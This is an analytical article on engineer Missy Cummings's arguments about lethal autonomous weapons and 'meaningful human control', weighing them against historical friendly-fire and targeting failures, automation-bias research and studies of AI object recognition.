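# Missy Cummings on lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

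## Cummings and the dispute over human control of weapons

Mary L. "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automated machines. Since 2017 she has written repeatedly about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a coalition of campaign groups wants a treaty against them. The campaigners' central demand is "meaningful human control", meaning that people should keep real, not nominal, control over attacks. Cummings thinks the phrase is close to useless, but she also thinks current AI is too unreliable to pick out moving targets, so some supporters and some opponents of the weapons criticize her. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, in which people approve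 a target and its conditions in advance and testers prove that the weapon outperforms people.

### Career, statements and funding

Cummings was a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, according to the author's note in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026). In 1994 the Navy chose her as one of the first women to fly the F/A-18 Hornet, then among the most advanced fighter jets. She told the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, in 2021 that she left partly because other pilots did not want her on the team and people she knew kept dying through "bad human-machine interaction". She earned a doctorate in systems engineering, did much of her work on drones during ten years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then ran a laboratory at Duke University. She now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University in Virginia.

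The drone research shaped Cummings's views. She watched operators sit for hours, painfully bored, and saw the Air Force let pilots take off and land drones by remote control so the pilots would feel needed, even though automation did it better. So when she compares a machine with a person, she has a tired or hurried person in mind.

Her main statements on weapons run as follows:

- In January 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, she argued that companies such as Google could outpace militaries in AI and that dangerous technology might enter use untested, as Ivers (2017), in *Who will have the AI edge?*, summarised it.
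- In December 2019, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the engineering magazine Technology and Society, she proposed certification in place of both meaningful human control and a ban.
- In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council that AI could strike fixed targets more ethically than a pilot under fire, but that it should not decide to fire at moving ones in her lifetime.
- In November 2023 she told the Associated Press that the US military's AI mostly assisted people, in remarks that Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported.
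- In 2025, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she called for a moratorium on generative AI (AI that produces text or images from patterns in its training data) in weapon control until researchers can predict its errors.
- In February 2026, in her paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports, she used the crash record of self-driving cars to argue for rigorous testing of military AI instead of an outright ban.

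Cummings was describing the situation in 2023 when she said, "There's no AI running around on its own." At the time, Bajak found little dispute among scientists and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years, and the Pentagon was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026. The announcement isn't evidence that weapons now choose their own targets, but Cummings's 2023 remark can't be assumed to describe the present.

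Cummings discloses that the US Office of Naval Research partly funded both the 2025 and the 2026 papers. The 2025 paper also discloses that, when the conference accepted it, she was an adviser to a privacy and civil liberties committee at Palantir, a company that sells AI software to militaries. Readers may fairly consider these ties when weighing her opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons, but her other positions would be awkward for the industry. She wants to end the legal protection that American weapon makers have when their products cause battlefield accidents, and in 2026 she criticised Palantir's co-owner Peter Thiel by name over his hostility to AI regulation.

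### What counts as autonomous

Cummings distinguishes automation from autonomy, and in the Carnegie Council interview she used a thermostat to explain the difference. An ordinary thermostat is automated. It turns the heat on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. An autonomous thermostat would estimate whether anyone wanted more heat, based on the hour, the owner's routine and whether the owner had a sweater on. It works with more variables, which are less clearly defined, and it has to guess. She admits that there is no crisp boundary between the two, and advises looking for the point inside a system where uncertainty grows until a wrong guess has serious consequences. A thermostat's owner can correct a wrong guess by turning a dial, but people may die if a fighter jet guesses wrong about its target.

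Many machines fall between automated and autonomous. Cummings's example in Technology and Society is the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that is highly automated and needs a little autonomy only when it loses contact with its operators and must land itself at an emergency airfield.

The US military defines autonomous weapons differently. Under the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the US definitions depend on what the operator does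 and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. It adds that states have not agreed on a definition in international talks.

These two approaches classify the same weapons differently. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to a mapped target planners have chosen beforehand. Cummings calls it a hybrid of automation and autonomy, and uses it to show that autonomous offensive weapons already exist. Under the Pentagon's directive it is at most semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. Cummings regards the Patriot air-defence system as mainly automated, but it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon because, in its automatic mode, it can select and engage incoming missiles unless someone intervenes.

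Cummings's definition of "autonomous" matters to her case against a ban. She warned in 2019 that banning autonomous offensive weapons would mean rejecting precise missiles already in use. That follows if the term covers the Tomahawk, but a treaty that used the Pentagon's definition would not ban that missile. Her definition is useful to engineers, who need to know how much a machine relies on guesswork when they test it. It is less useful to diplomats because it does not establish whether a person or the machine chose the target.

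The official wording may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Cummings also makes American policy sound stricter than its text. In the 2025 paper she wrote that the Pentagon "insists on having a human in the weapons delivery loop" where a system contains AI, and she took this as a tacit admission that the AI cannot be trusted. But according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a demanding review by senior officials, with some exemptions, but does not ban the weapons or require a human in the loop. Her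 claim fits practice better, since drone missions do have several layers of human oversight.

### Attack, defence and the law

Cummings is more willing to give machines control of defensive weapons than offensive ones. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to notice a problem and react, so she accepts that defenders facing incoming rockets must sometimes let a machine launch the interceptor. She describes an autonomous offensive weapon as one that receives a goal, such as finding and killing the enemy, and pursues it alone until it is met. Most current attacks do not work this way. In her F/A-18, she would carry a radar-guided missile close to an enemy aircraft, give it an initial estimate of the target's position, fire, and turn away once the missile had its own radar lock. Armed drone crews do much the same job from a safe distance, and a person still identifies the target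 and approves the launch.

The reason Cummings gives for trusting defensive AI is weaker than her conclusion. She told the Carnegie Council that AI may cause a weapon to hold fire because "not firing is a safe state", and she gave Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, as an acceptable use. But that reason does not cover Iron Dome, which does fire. A better argument would be that it shoots at rockets, which follow fairly predictable paths, and seldom has to decide whether something is a person.

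Two principles of the law of armed conflict bind attackers whatever weapon they use. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Recognising an object is only part of either task. In the 2025 paper, Cummings recalls an Iraqi plant that American forces bombed in 1991. An English-language sign outside identified it as a baby milk factory, but the Americans said that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons. People still argue over who was right, and even a perfect camera could not have settled the question by reading the sign.

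Cummings makes the commander who approves a target responsible for applying both principles. But civilians can arrive between approval and impact. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, so a strike may be unlawful even if the decision to approve it was lawful. She partly addresses this by asking that people certify the conditions of an attack as well as the target, and that the weapon be able to respond to change.

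### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase spread through the work of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the same protocol's article on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the British government gave assurances that its weapons would remain under human control. Article 36 asked what kind of control that meant and called for meaningful human control over each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began work the same year, took up the demand, as did the AI researchers who signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

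Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the thinking behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 paper for Article 36. They started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. They also held that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. The word "meaningful" was there to exclude that kind of control. The phrase was also useful in diplomacy because many governments could agree that people should stay in charge, even without agreeing on what autonomy was, and could then work out how to put that principle into practice.

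Cummings writes that "meaningful human control" could mean several things. It might require a person to launch the weapon, to monitor it until impact with the power to abort or redirect it, or to decide beforehand which target to attack and under what conditions. She argues in Technology and Society that because these interpretations differ so much, the term is "ill-defined" and possibly a red herring.

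Cummings dismisses the idea that launching a weapon counts as meaningful human control, because the person launching it may be 4,000 miles away. Distance is a poor test, since the officials who approve a cruise-missile target are also far from it, and she considers their approval the most meaningful control available. Those officials have information and time that a hurried launcher may lack. Her case against monitoring is better, because the person monitoring has seconds to act, an incomplete picture and a heavy workload, and often makes mistakes. She endorses the remaining option, prior approval, so she has in effect chosen one meaning of meaningful human control even though she calls it "illusory".

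In 2025 Cummings criticized Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who had written in *Foreign Affairs* that human control is "often more nominal than real". Their claim resembles her own complaint, but she disagrees with their reason for it. They attributed this to the progress of AI and wanted less human intervention in combat, whereas she thinks that people supervise badly under pressure and that AI is still not good enough to replace them.

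### Can anyone make the term precise?

In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. This proposal allows an operator to launch a missile without watching it all the way to the target, but it excludes a launch by someone who knows nothing about the target, however near that person is. It also makes testing part of human control, whereas Cummings presents certification as an alternative to it.

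The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini went further in 2021, in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. They gave the human three roles: to act as a fail-safe who helps stop an attack from going wrong and breaking the law, to ensure that someone can be held legally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They let the amount of control vary with the weapon and the setting, but by default they require the stricter levels because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. They allow looser control only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement, with rocket defence the obvious candidate.

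Judged by this model, Cummings's scheme does well on responsibility. She notes that when commanders err in approving a target, the line of accountability is clear. The scheme may also do well on moral agency, at least where a commander has approved a particular building rather than a general description of the enemy. It differs from the model on the fail-safe. After launch, Cummings would rely on a tested machine, and she imagines a future missile that detects a child in the final seconds and diverts itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the human as the fail-safe unless states agree otherwise.

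In 2026 the debate turned to terminology. A July article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as phrases that people use interchangeably, although some concern technical capacity and others military policy. The article defines the terms separately and recommends that the Pentagon update its definitions, not overhaul them. CSIS holds that the new directive will matter only if it revises the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Drafts before the UN expert group in Geneva were already using "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording makes clear that the requirement varies, but a government that wants to do very little can interpret "appropriate" as loosely as "meaningful".

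Vagueness alone is not enough reason to reject meaningful human control. Proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which no treaty quantifies, yet commanders and courts work with it and Cummings herself relies on the principle. Her own certification standard is also imprecise. It requires a weapon to be significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, but she leaves it to future international standards to specify which humans, which circumstances and how much better. Rejecting meaningful human control for imprecision would therefore mean rejecting certification too.

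Her more serious objection is that people cannot do what the stricter versions of meaningful human control require. In the 2026 paper, she argues that weapons move too fast for humans to oversee them meaningfully. If she is right, rewording the requirement that someone monitor each weapon until impact would not make it workable. Her argument still leaves room to require an informed human decision before launch, and on that point she and the campaigners agree more than their language suggests.

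## Human error in combat, and the line between fixed and moving targets

Cummings doubts that a person in the loop is really in control of an attack. That person must notice what is happening, work out what it means and act before the weapon hits. Combat leaves little time for this, and the information is usually incomplete. Stress and a heavy workload make mistakes more likely, and a person in a hurry is tempted to accept a computer's recommendation. A person may therefore have the authority to stop an attack without being able to use it well. In Technology and Society, Cummings calls this "very far from meaningful human control".

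Human error alone doesn't show that a machine would do better. Cummings compares the two separately, and her answer depends on the target. If planners have chosen a fixed target in advance, she would rather send a missile than a pilot. If the target moves or appears unexpectedly, she wants people to decide, because machines are even worse than people at identifying such targets. She illustrates the argument with two American disasters.

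### The embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. Cummings says the intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, and she blames faulty maps and a flawed review. Tenet (1999) gave the official account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to Congress as director of the CIA. He cited the same causes but identified the target as the headquarters of Yugoslavia's military supply directorate, some 300 metres from the embassy.

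The CIA had a street address for the headquarters but no coordinates. In mid-April an officer tried to find the building with three maps, none of which marked it or showed the embassy's current location. The officer used a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position, and mistakenly chose the embassy. The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but no one asked how the officer had found it. Military reviewers then checked the coordinates against a database in what Tenet called a circular process, which could not expose the original error. The databases that should have protected the embassy still listed it at its old site, four miles away.

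One intelligence officer, who had heard about the target by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block from the chosen building. He phoned the task force in Naples on May 4 and found supporting evidence that evening, but did not pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he returned on May 7, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. By the time he got through to the task force again, the aircraft was on its way.

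These mistakes were made over weeks, so combat pressure on the crew does not explain them. In his testimony as deputy defense secretary, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) said that the bomber crew "did exactly what it was told to do". A Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit the embassy too. Cummings accepts that precise weapons go wrong when people choose the wrong target or enter it incorrectly. But she considers final target approval the most meaningful point of human control, and in this case that approval was nominal. According to Hamre, senior officials normally assumed that someone had located the target properly, and the file did not describe how.

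Cummings answers that when approval goes wrong, the line of accountability is at least clear, but it was not very clear in this case. Tenet took ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, Hamre told the same hearing that the bombing was the Defense Department's error, and Tenet added that no single organisation or person had caused it.

The embassy strike was also the only case Hamre knew of, among more than 900 targets attacked, in which planners had put the target in the wrong building. He counted 30 cases of unintended damage, including ten in which the forces hit the intended target but also killed civilians. In one of those ten, a passenger train reached the aim point on a railway bridge just as the bomb arrived. Cummings lists bridges among the static targets that suit autonomous weapons, but people move across bridges, so a good map removes only some of the uncertainty.

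### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Cummings's other case involved moving targets that pilots had to identify in flight. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurds in northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for both flights. Cummings writes that one member of its crew had let the helicopters into the zone, but the controller speaking to the F-15s did not know this.

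GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, is the fullest check on her account. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts, and the AWACS crew did not tell them that friendly helicopters were nearby. The pilots also sent electronic signals that should have drawn an identifying reply from friendly aircraft. The lead pilot saw a correct reply for about a second and later attributed it to an equipment fault. Each pilot then flew past once. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three, and they were probably too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The wingman had not identified the helicopters but did not say so, and both men fired.

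Other mistakes went back months. Leveson, Allen and Storey write in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that extra fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' wings made them look more like Hinds, and that the fighter pilots had trained on pictures without the tanks. The Army's radios were incompatible with the anti-jamming mode the fighters used. Helicopter pilots had complained about this six months before the shootdown, but nobody fitted new radios until afterward. Cummings says one government investigation found 130 causal human errors. Leveson and colleagues trace the figure to an Air Combat Command official familiar with the investigations, who spoke of more than 130 mistakes. The figure is better read as a sign of how much went wrong than as an exact count of causes.

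Cummings uses the shootdown to show what time pressure does to people, but the officials GAO interviewed saw no reason to hurry. The helicopters posed no threat, and the mission director said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". The rules were meant to slow engagements down by requiring pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the power to call off an attack, but these pilots did not report to him. The task force's commander suspected that rivalry was partly to blame, since two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and might have shot the helicopters down instead.

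The pilots therefore created much of the pressure themselves. That supports Cummings's low opinion of human judgement in combat, because the pilots had time and did not use it. But it weakens the case for removing people from the decision. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders changed the rules of engagement and added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule. After the embassy bombing, US agencies sped up their database corrections and agreed to report whenever an embassy moved. In both cases, the changes gave people better information. An autonomous fighter in 1994 would have needed those changes too, because it would have had the same incomplete schedule and unreliable electronic replies.

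### How people lose control

The half-second reaction lag that Cummings often mentions played no real part in either disaster, but it matters when defending against an incoming rocket or in the last moments of a missile's flight. Remote operators face further delays because signals take time to travel and flat screens show less than a person on the spot would see. In 2023, a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. According to Cummings, the drone had no rules for protecting itself, and delays kept its remote supervisors from intervening.

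A pilot attacking a building has too much to do. The pilot must get the aircraft to the release point while watching for anti-aircraft missiles and checking whether civilians have entered the area. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, so the pilot could in principle redirect one that is heading for the wrong building. But the pilot has only seconds to notice the mistake, and is still under threat. Drone crews are not in that danger, but they too must interpret a lot of information quickly.

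The drone operators Cummings watched had the opposite problem. They were bored because they had too little to do, and people in that position may lose both skill and awareness of what is going on. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings therefore advised designers to keep operators involved in decisions even when more automation would be more efficient. Her advice complicates any plan to let a machine run until a person needs to step in, because that person may be least prepared at that moment.

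Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Cummings's 2004 conference paper on the subject drew on an earlier experiment. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes that experiment. The Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and the researchers wanted to know how much a computer should help in choosing which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 University of Virginia students for about an hour and a half, and excluded six others who did badly on a quiz. The students worked from printed mock-ups of a screen. One version showed only the missile data, and the other also highlighted suggested solutions. The researchers concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could produce automation bias. They recommended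 letting the computer rule out unsuitable missiles, such as those short of fuel, but keeping its role in the final choice small.

This is modest evidence about combat, since the participants were students using paper sheets, not naval officers at a console. Other research points the same way. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 people followed at least one wrong automated instruction, although they could have checked it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in its case studies that training does not remove the problem and that interface design contributes to the bias even among pilots. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, using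 displays that were confusing and often wrong.

Better design and clearer responsibility can reduce these errors. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of them when they had to justify their decisions. Some failures that look like poor judgement start with a badly designed display. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, believing it was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their screen did not show the rate of climb, so they had to work it out by comparing readings during combat.

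Cummings also worried that technology could weaken an operator's conscience. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) examines the ethics of interfaces for highly autonomous weapons. Her 2006 article defines a moral buffer as something that lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. She also objected to a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. A computer can also act as a buffer if users come to feel that the computer made the decision.

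Cummings's early work is in some tension with her later preference for missiles. In 2006 she treated distance from the fighting as a moral danger, but by 2019 she saw it as partly an advantage, because a distant operator is not afraid of being shot. Both effects may be real, though the moral danger also applies to the official who approves a missile strike from an office, and her later scheme depends on that official.

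### Why uncertainty decides who does what

Cummings divides the work between people and machines by how much uncertainty remains once the weapon is on its way. For a fixed target, analysts and weapons specialists may spend days or weeks on the plan, and a senior official consults lawyers before approving it. The pilot only delivers the weapon, and a Tomahawk missile can do that from more than 1,000 miles away, with no pilot to get tired or be put at risk. It navigates by comparing the ground below with stored digital images. Cummings considers it much more accurate than a pilot, though each missile costs about $1 million and takes a lot of planning. Only a small percentage of targets are fixed and mapped well enough for it.

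A moving target requires judgement during the attack. In 2025 Cummings set out four levels of reasoning: physical skill, following rules, applying knowledge when no rule fits, and the expertise needed when almost everything is uncertain. Drones reliably stay steady in the air and follow mission rules. She thinks no drone can reason at the two higher levels, so people must supervise them. The main obstacle is machine vision, which can label a truck as a tank with high confidence.

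The division between fixed and moving targets is sensible, but the Tomahawk supports it less than Cummings suggests. The missile's record shows that a machine can deliver a warhead better than a pilot can, but because people choose its targets, the record is little evidence of whether a machine can choose what to attack. Its image matching also doesn't use machine learning. When Cummings told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that it was "more ethical" to let AI attack static targets, she had in mind systems that recognise buildings from many images, and those systems would need their own track record.

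### When holding fire is safe

Cummings makes one exception for moving targets. AI may stop a weapon from firing at them, because she regards not firing as the safe state. She gave the Carnegie Council an example soon after an American strike in Afghanistan hit a car with children in it. A person would approve the target and launch the missile. Onboard software would check for children during the approach and, if it found any, steer the missile to a place already known to be empty.

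This works because the two mistakes have different consequences. If the software misses a child, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it sees a child who isn't there, the attacker wastes a missile and the target may escape. Suppose children are present at 10 of 1,000 strikes, and the software detects them 80% of the time and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other strikes. It would divert the missile in eight of the ten strikes where children are present, and needlessly in about 50 others. A commander might well accept that, even though the same software would be far too unreliable to choose targets.

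But missiles already in flight have to come down somewhere, and in this example the software would divert nearly 60 of them. In a city, a place that was empty during planning may have people in it when a missile arrives. Commanders who trust the software may also approve strikes they would otherwise have refused, which is automation bias at an earlier stage. In air defence, holding fire isn't safe if the incoming rocket is real. The case for the exception is strongest before launch, when a machine's uncertain result can delay an attack and give people time to look again.

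### Nominal control at higher speed

Elbaum and Panter, whose 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article Cummings criticized, wanted militaries to let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". Cummings called such statements "wildly optimistic" and attributed them to policy pundits with no technical background in AI. That description is unfair to Elbaum, who is a professor of computer science. Her criticism also hides how much she agrees with them, since she wants nobody to intervene once a Tomahawk is on its way to an approved building.

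The main disagreement is about moving targets. Cummings can say, without contradicting herself, that people are bad at identifying them and that machines are worse. To prove this, she would need error rates for people and machines identifying the same targets under the same conditions. Her 2019 article gives no such rates, only two cases that she picked because people failed.

Since then, AI has also sped up the human part of the work. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, described how American forces fighting Iran had used Maven, a military system that sorts intelligence and picks out possible targets, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it. The group cites reports that AI helped the forces find and strike targets faster than people could have alone. It also notes targeting mistakes in the campaign and says it is unclear whether analysts can properly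 assess the system's recommendations. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These informed warnings fit the older research on automation bias, but they do not measure how often analysts catch a bad recommendation.

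Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defence. Five seconds is ten times the half-second reaction lag, which is long enough to press a button but not to investigate. The lead F-15 pilot misidentified the Black Hawks after looking at them for up to four seconds, and the Patriot operators also erred, with ten seconds to decide.

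Faster targeting could also make strikes on fixed targets riskier, although they looked like the safest part of Cummings's scheme. She trusts these strikes because teams have days or weeks to study the targets. If software proposes buildings faster than those teams can check them, a building may get little more scrutiny than a moving truck. The reviewers of the embassy strike had about three weeks and still did not notice that the coordinates were for the wrong building.

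## Whether AI can tell targets apart

### Four levels of reasoning

Cummings uses four levels of reasoning to explain why she leaves moving targets to people. The first three come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1983 sorted human behaviour by whether it relies on skill, rules or knowledge. Cummings added expertise as the fourth, and in her 2017 Chatham House paper she illustrated the other three with flying. A pilot who keeps the aircraft level by watching the dials is using skill, which practice makes nearly automatic. When a fire light comes on, the pilot follows rules by turning to a checklist. The pilot needs knowledge when no checklist quite fits, as when Captain Chesley Sullenberger lost both engines over New York in 2009 and had to judge whether he could reach an airport or should land on the Hudson River. Experts cope with the greatest uncertainty, often by acting on a quick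 judgement without comparing every option. Cummings puts the decision to release a weapon at the level of expertise.

Skill is the easiest level to automate, because sensors continuously measure the gap between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing, and equations can close it. The rules level also suits computers, provided the rules cover the situation. In a 2025 paper, Cummings imagines a drone that has mastered both levels but still mistakes a truck for a tank. On a reconnaissance flight the mistake may not matter, but an armed drone that acted on it could kill the driver.

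Cummings illustrates expertise with the Iraqi "baby milk factory". Before bombing it, someone would have to work out whether the plant had ever made milk or weapons, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Most of these questions cannot be answered from the air.

These examples involve different problems. Mistaking a truck for a tank is an error of recognition, which better software might fix. The factory requires intelligence work and judgement. It also doesn't move, so it ought to be one of the easier cases under Cummings's division between static and dynamic targets. The important question is how sure anyone can be about the target, and movement is only one source of uncertainty. Her framework helps identify what kind of uncertainty a weapon will face. But it includes no test of when a machine has reached the knowledge level, so it can't by itself show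 that no machine has.

Cummings's technical argument about dynamic targets concerns what she calls a world model, the machine's continually updated picture of its surroundings. A drone flying a route can manage with a map, a radar and a list of no-fly zones, while a driverless car has to track everyone nearby and predict where they will be in a few seconds. In 2017 she considered it "multiple orders of magnitude more difficult" to identify a particular truck carrying particular people with enough certainty to fire.

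Cummings's forecasts have become more pessimistic. In 2017 she thought that letting a machine decide whether a target met the criteria for attack was "still several years away". In 2019, in Technology and Society, she wrote that machines could not handle such engagements "for now", but that it was far too early to say they never would. In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council that AI would not be fit to make the choice in her lifetime. She argued that a neural network, however many layers it has, learns numerical weights from examples and cannot recognise anything that does not match them. She cited no new measurement for the longer forecast. In the same interview she said that software to recognise children in a targeted car was "not that hard to do", although that also requires identifying people in a moving target.

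### The overturned school bus

Her main evidence in 2019 was a set of pictures from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). A neural network recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal poses but misread them when they were tipped over or turned. The researchers rendered detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background and showed the images to Inception-v3, a Google network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

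The network named 83% of the objects correctly at ordinary angles. When the researchers rotated the objects at random and varied their position and distance, it labeled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of images. Turning an object about ten degrees could cause an error. Adding the misread poses to the training data did little to help the network recognize other objects of the same kind.

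That 3% doesn't measure how often the network would be wrong on a road or a battlefield, because random rotation produces many views that hardly anyone would ever see, such as a bus upside down. Cummings replies, fairly, that odd poses are normal in war, but even there some are more common than others. The network's median confidence was also lower for wrong labels (0.21) than for right ones (0.41), so a low score would have given some warning, though Alcorn and colleagues still found many mistakes made with high confidence.

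The 2018 experiment did not compare AI with people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues did so in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024). They showed people and models 147 images of objects and asked them to choose between two labels for each, so guessing would have scored 50%.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
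| People, image shown for 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because another network misread them, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks. On the other rotated images, people still scored nearly 100%, while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%. But Gemini's result shows that by 2024 at least one general-purpose model could recognise familiar objects in strange poses about as well as people could, so Cummings's 2019 pictures no longer show a limit on neural networks in general.

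They may still show a problem for weapons. The images had no smoke, camouflage or background, and choosing between two labels is much easier than searching a landscape. Even Gemini's error rate could be too high. If one in every hundred vehicles on a road is a tank, software that mistakes trucks for tanks 2.3% of the time would flag more than two trucks for each tank. People with the human error rate in the table would flag about one truck per tank.

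Ollikka and colleagues also found that the vision networks tended to fail on the same images, while people made different mistakes. For instance, all five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick. A pilot's mistake usually affects one attack, but a thousand drones running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day.

Models have done worse at working out how objects are arranged in space. In *Seeing Across Views* (2025), a test using robot scenes photographed from several angles, GPT-5 scored 56% and people 91%. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) found systematic failures in judging which way objects face. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) gave models 615 pairs of images and asked which object could not be in the same position in both views. These tests support Cummings on spatial reasoning, though they predate the strongest models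 of late 2026.

### What self-driving cars show

Militaries seldom share their failures, so Cummings turns to self-driving cars, which also have to recognise things and act on what they find. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) divides California crashes from 2023 into four groups. Possible false detections account for 50%, unexpected actions by others for 33%, missed detections for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. In a false detection, the car brakes hard for something that isn't there and is hit from behind. Cummings calls this a hallucination, the word she also uses when a chatbot makes things up.

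In her 2025 paper, Cummings instead says that false detections caused only about twice as many crashes as missed ones, which would make them roughly 20% of the total. Both papers appear to rely on a 2024 study by Cummings and Bauchwitz. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), that study covered more than 200 crashes involving three companies' self-driving cars. In nearly half, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and missed detections caused 10% of the crashes. The share of rear-end collisions fits the 50% figure. Land Line also reports that rear-end collisions were about twice as common for self-driving cars as for human drivers, so Cummings may have confused that comparison with the one between false and missed detections.

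Even the 50% figure covers suspected rather than confirmed false detections. A driver can also run into a robotaxi that has braked for a real pedestrian or is waiting at a red light, which is presumably why Cummings calls these detections "possible".

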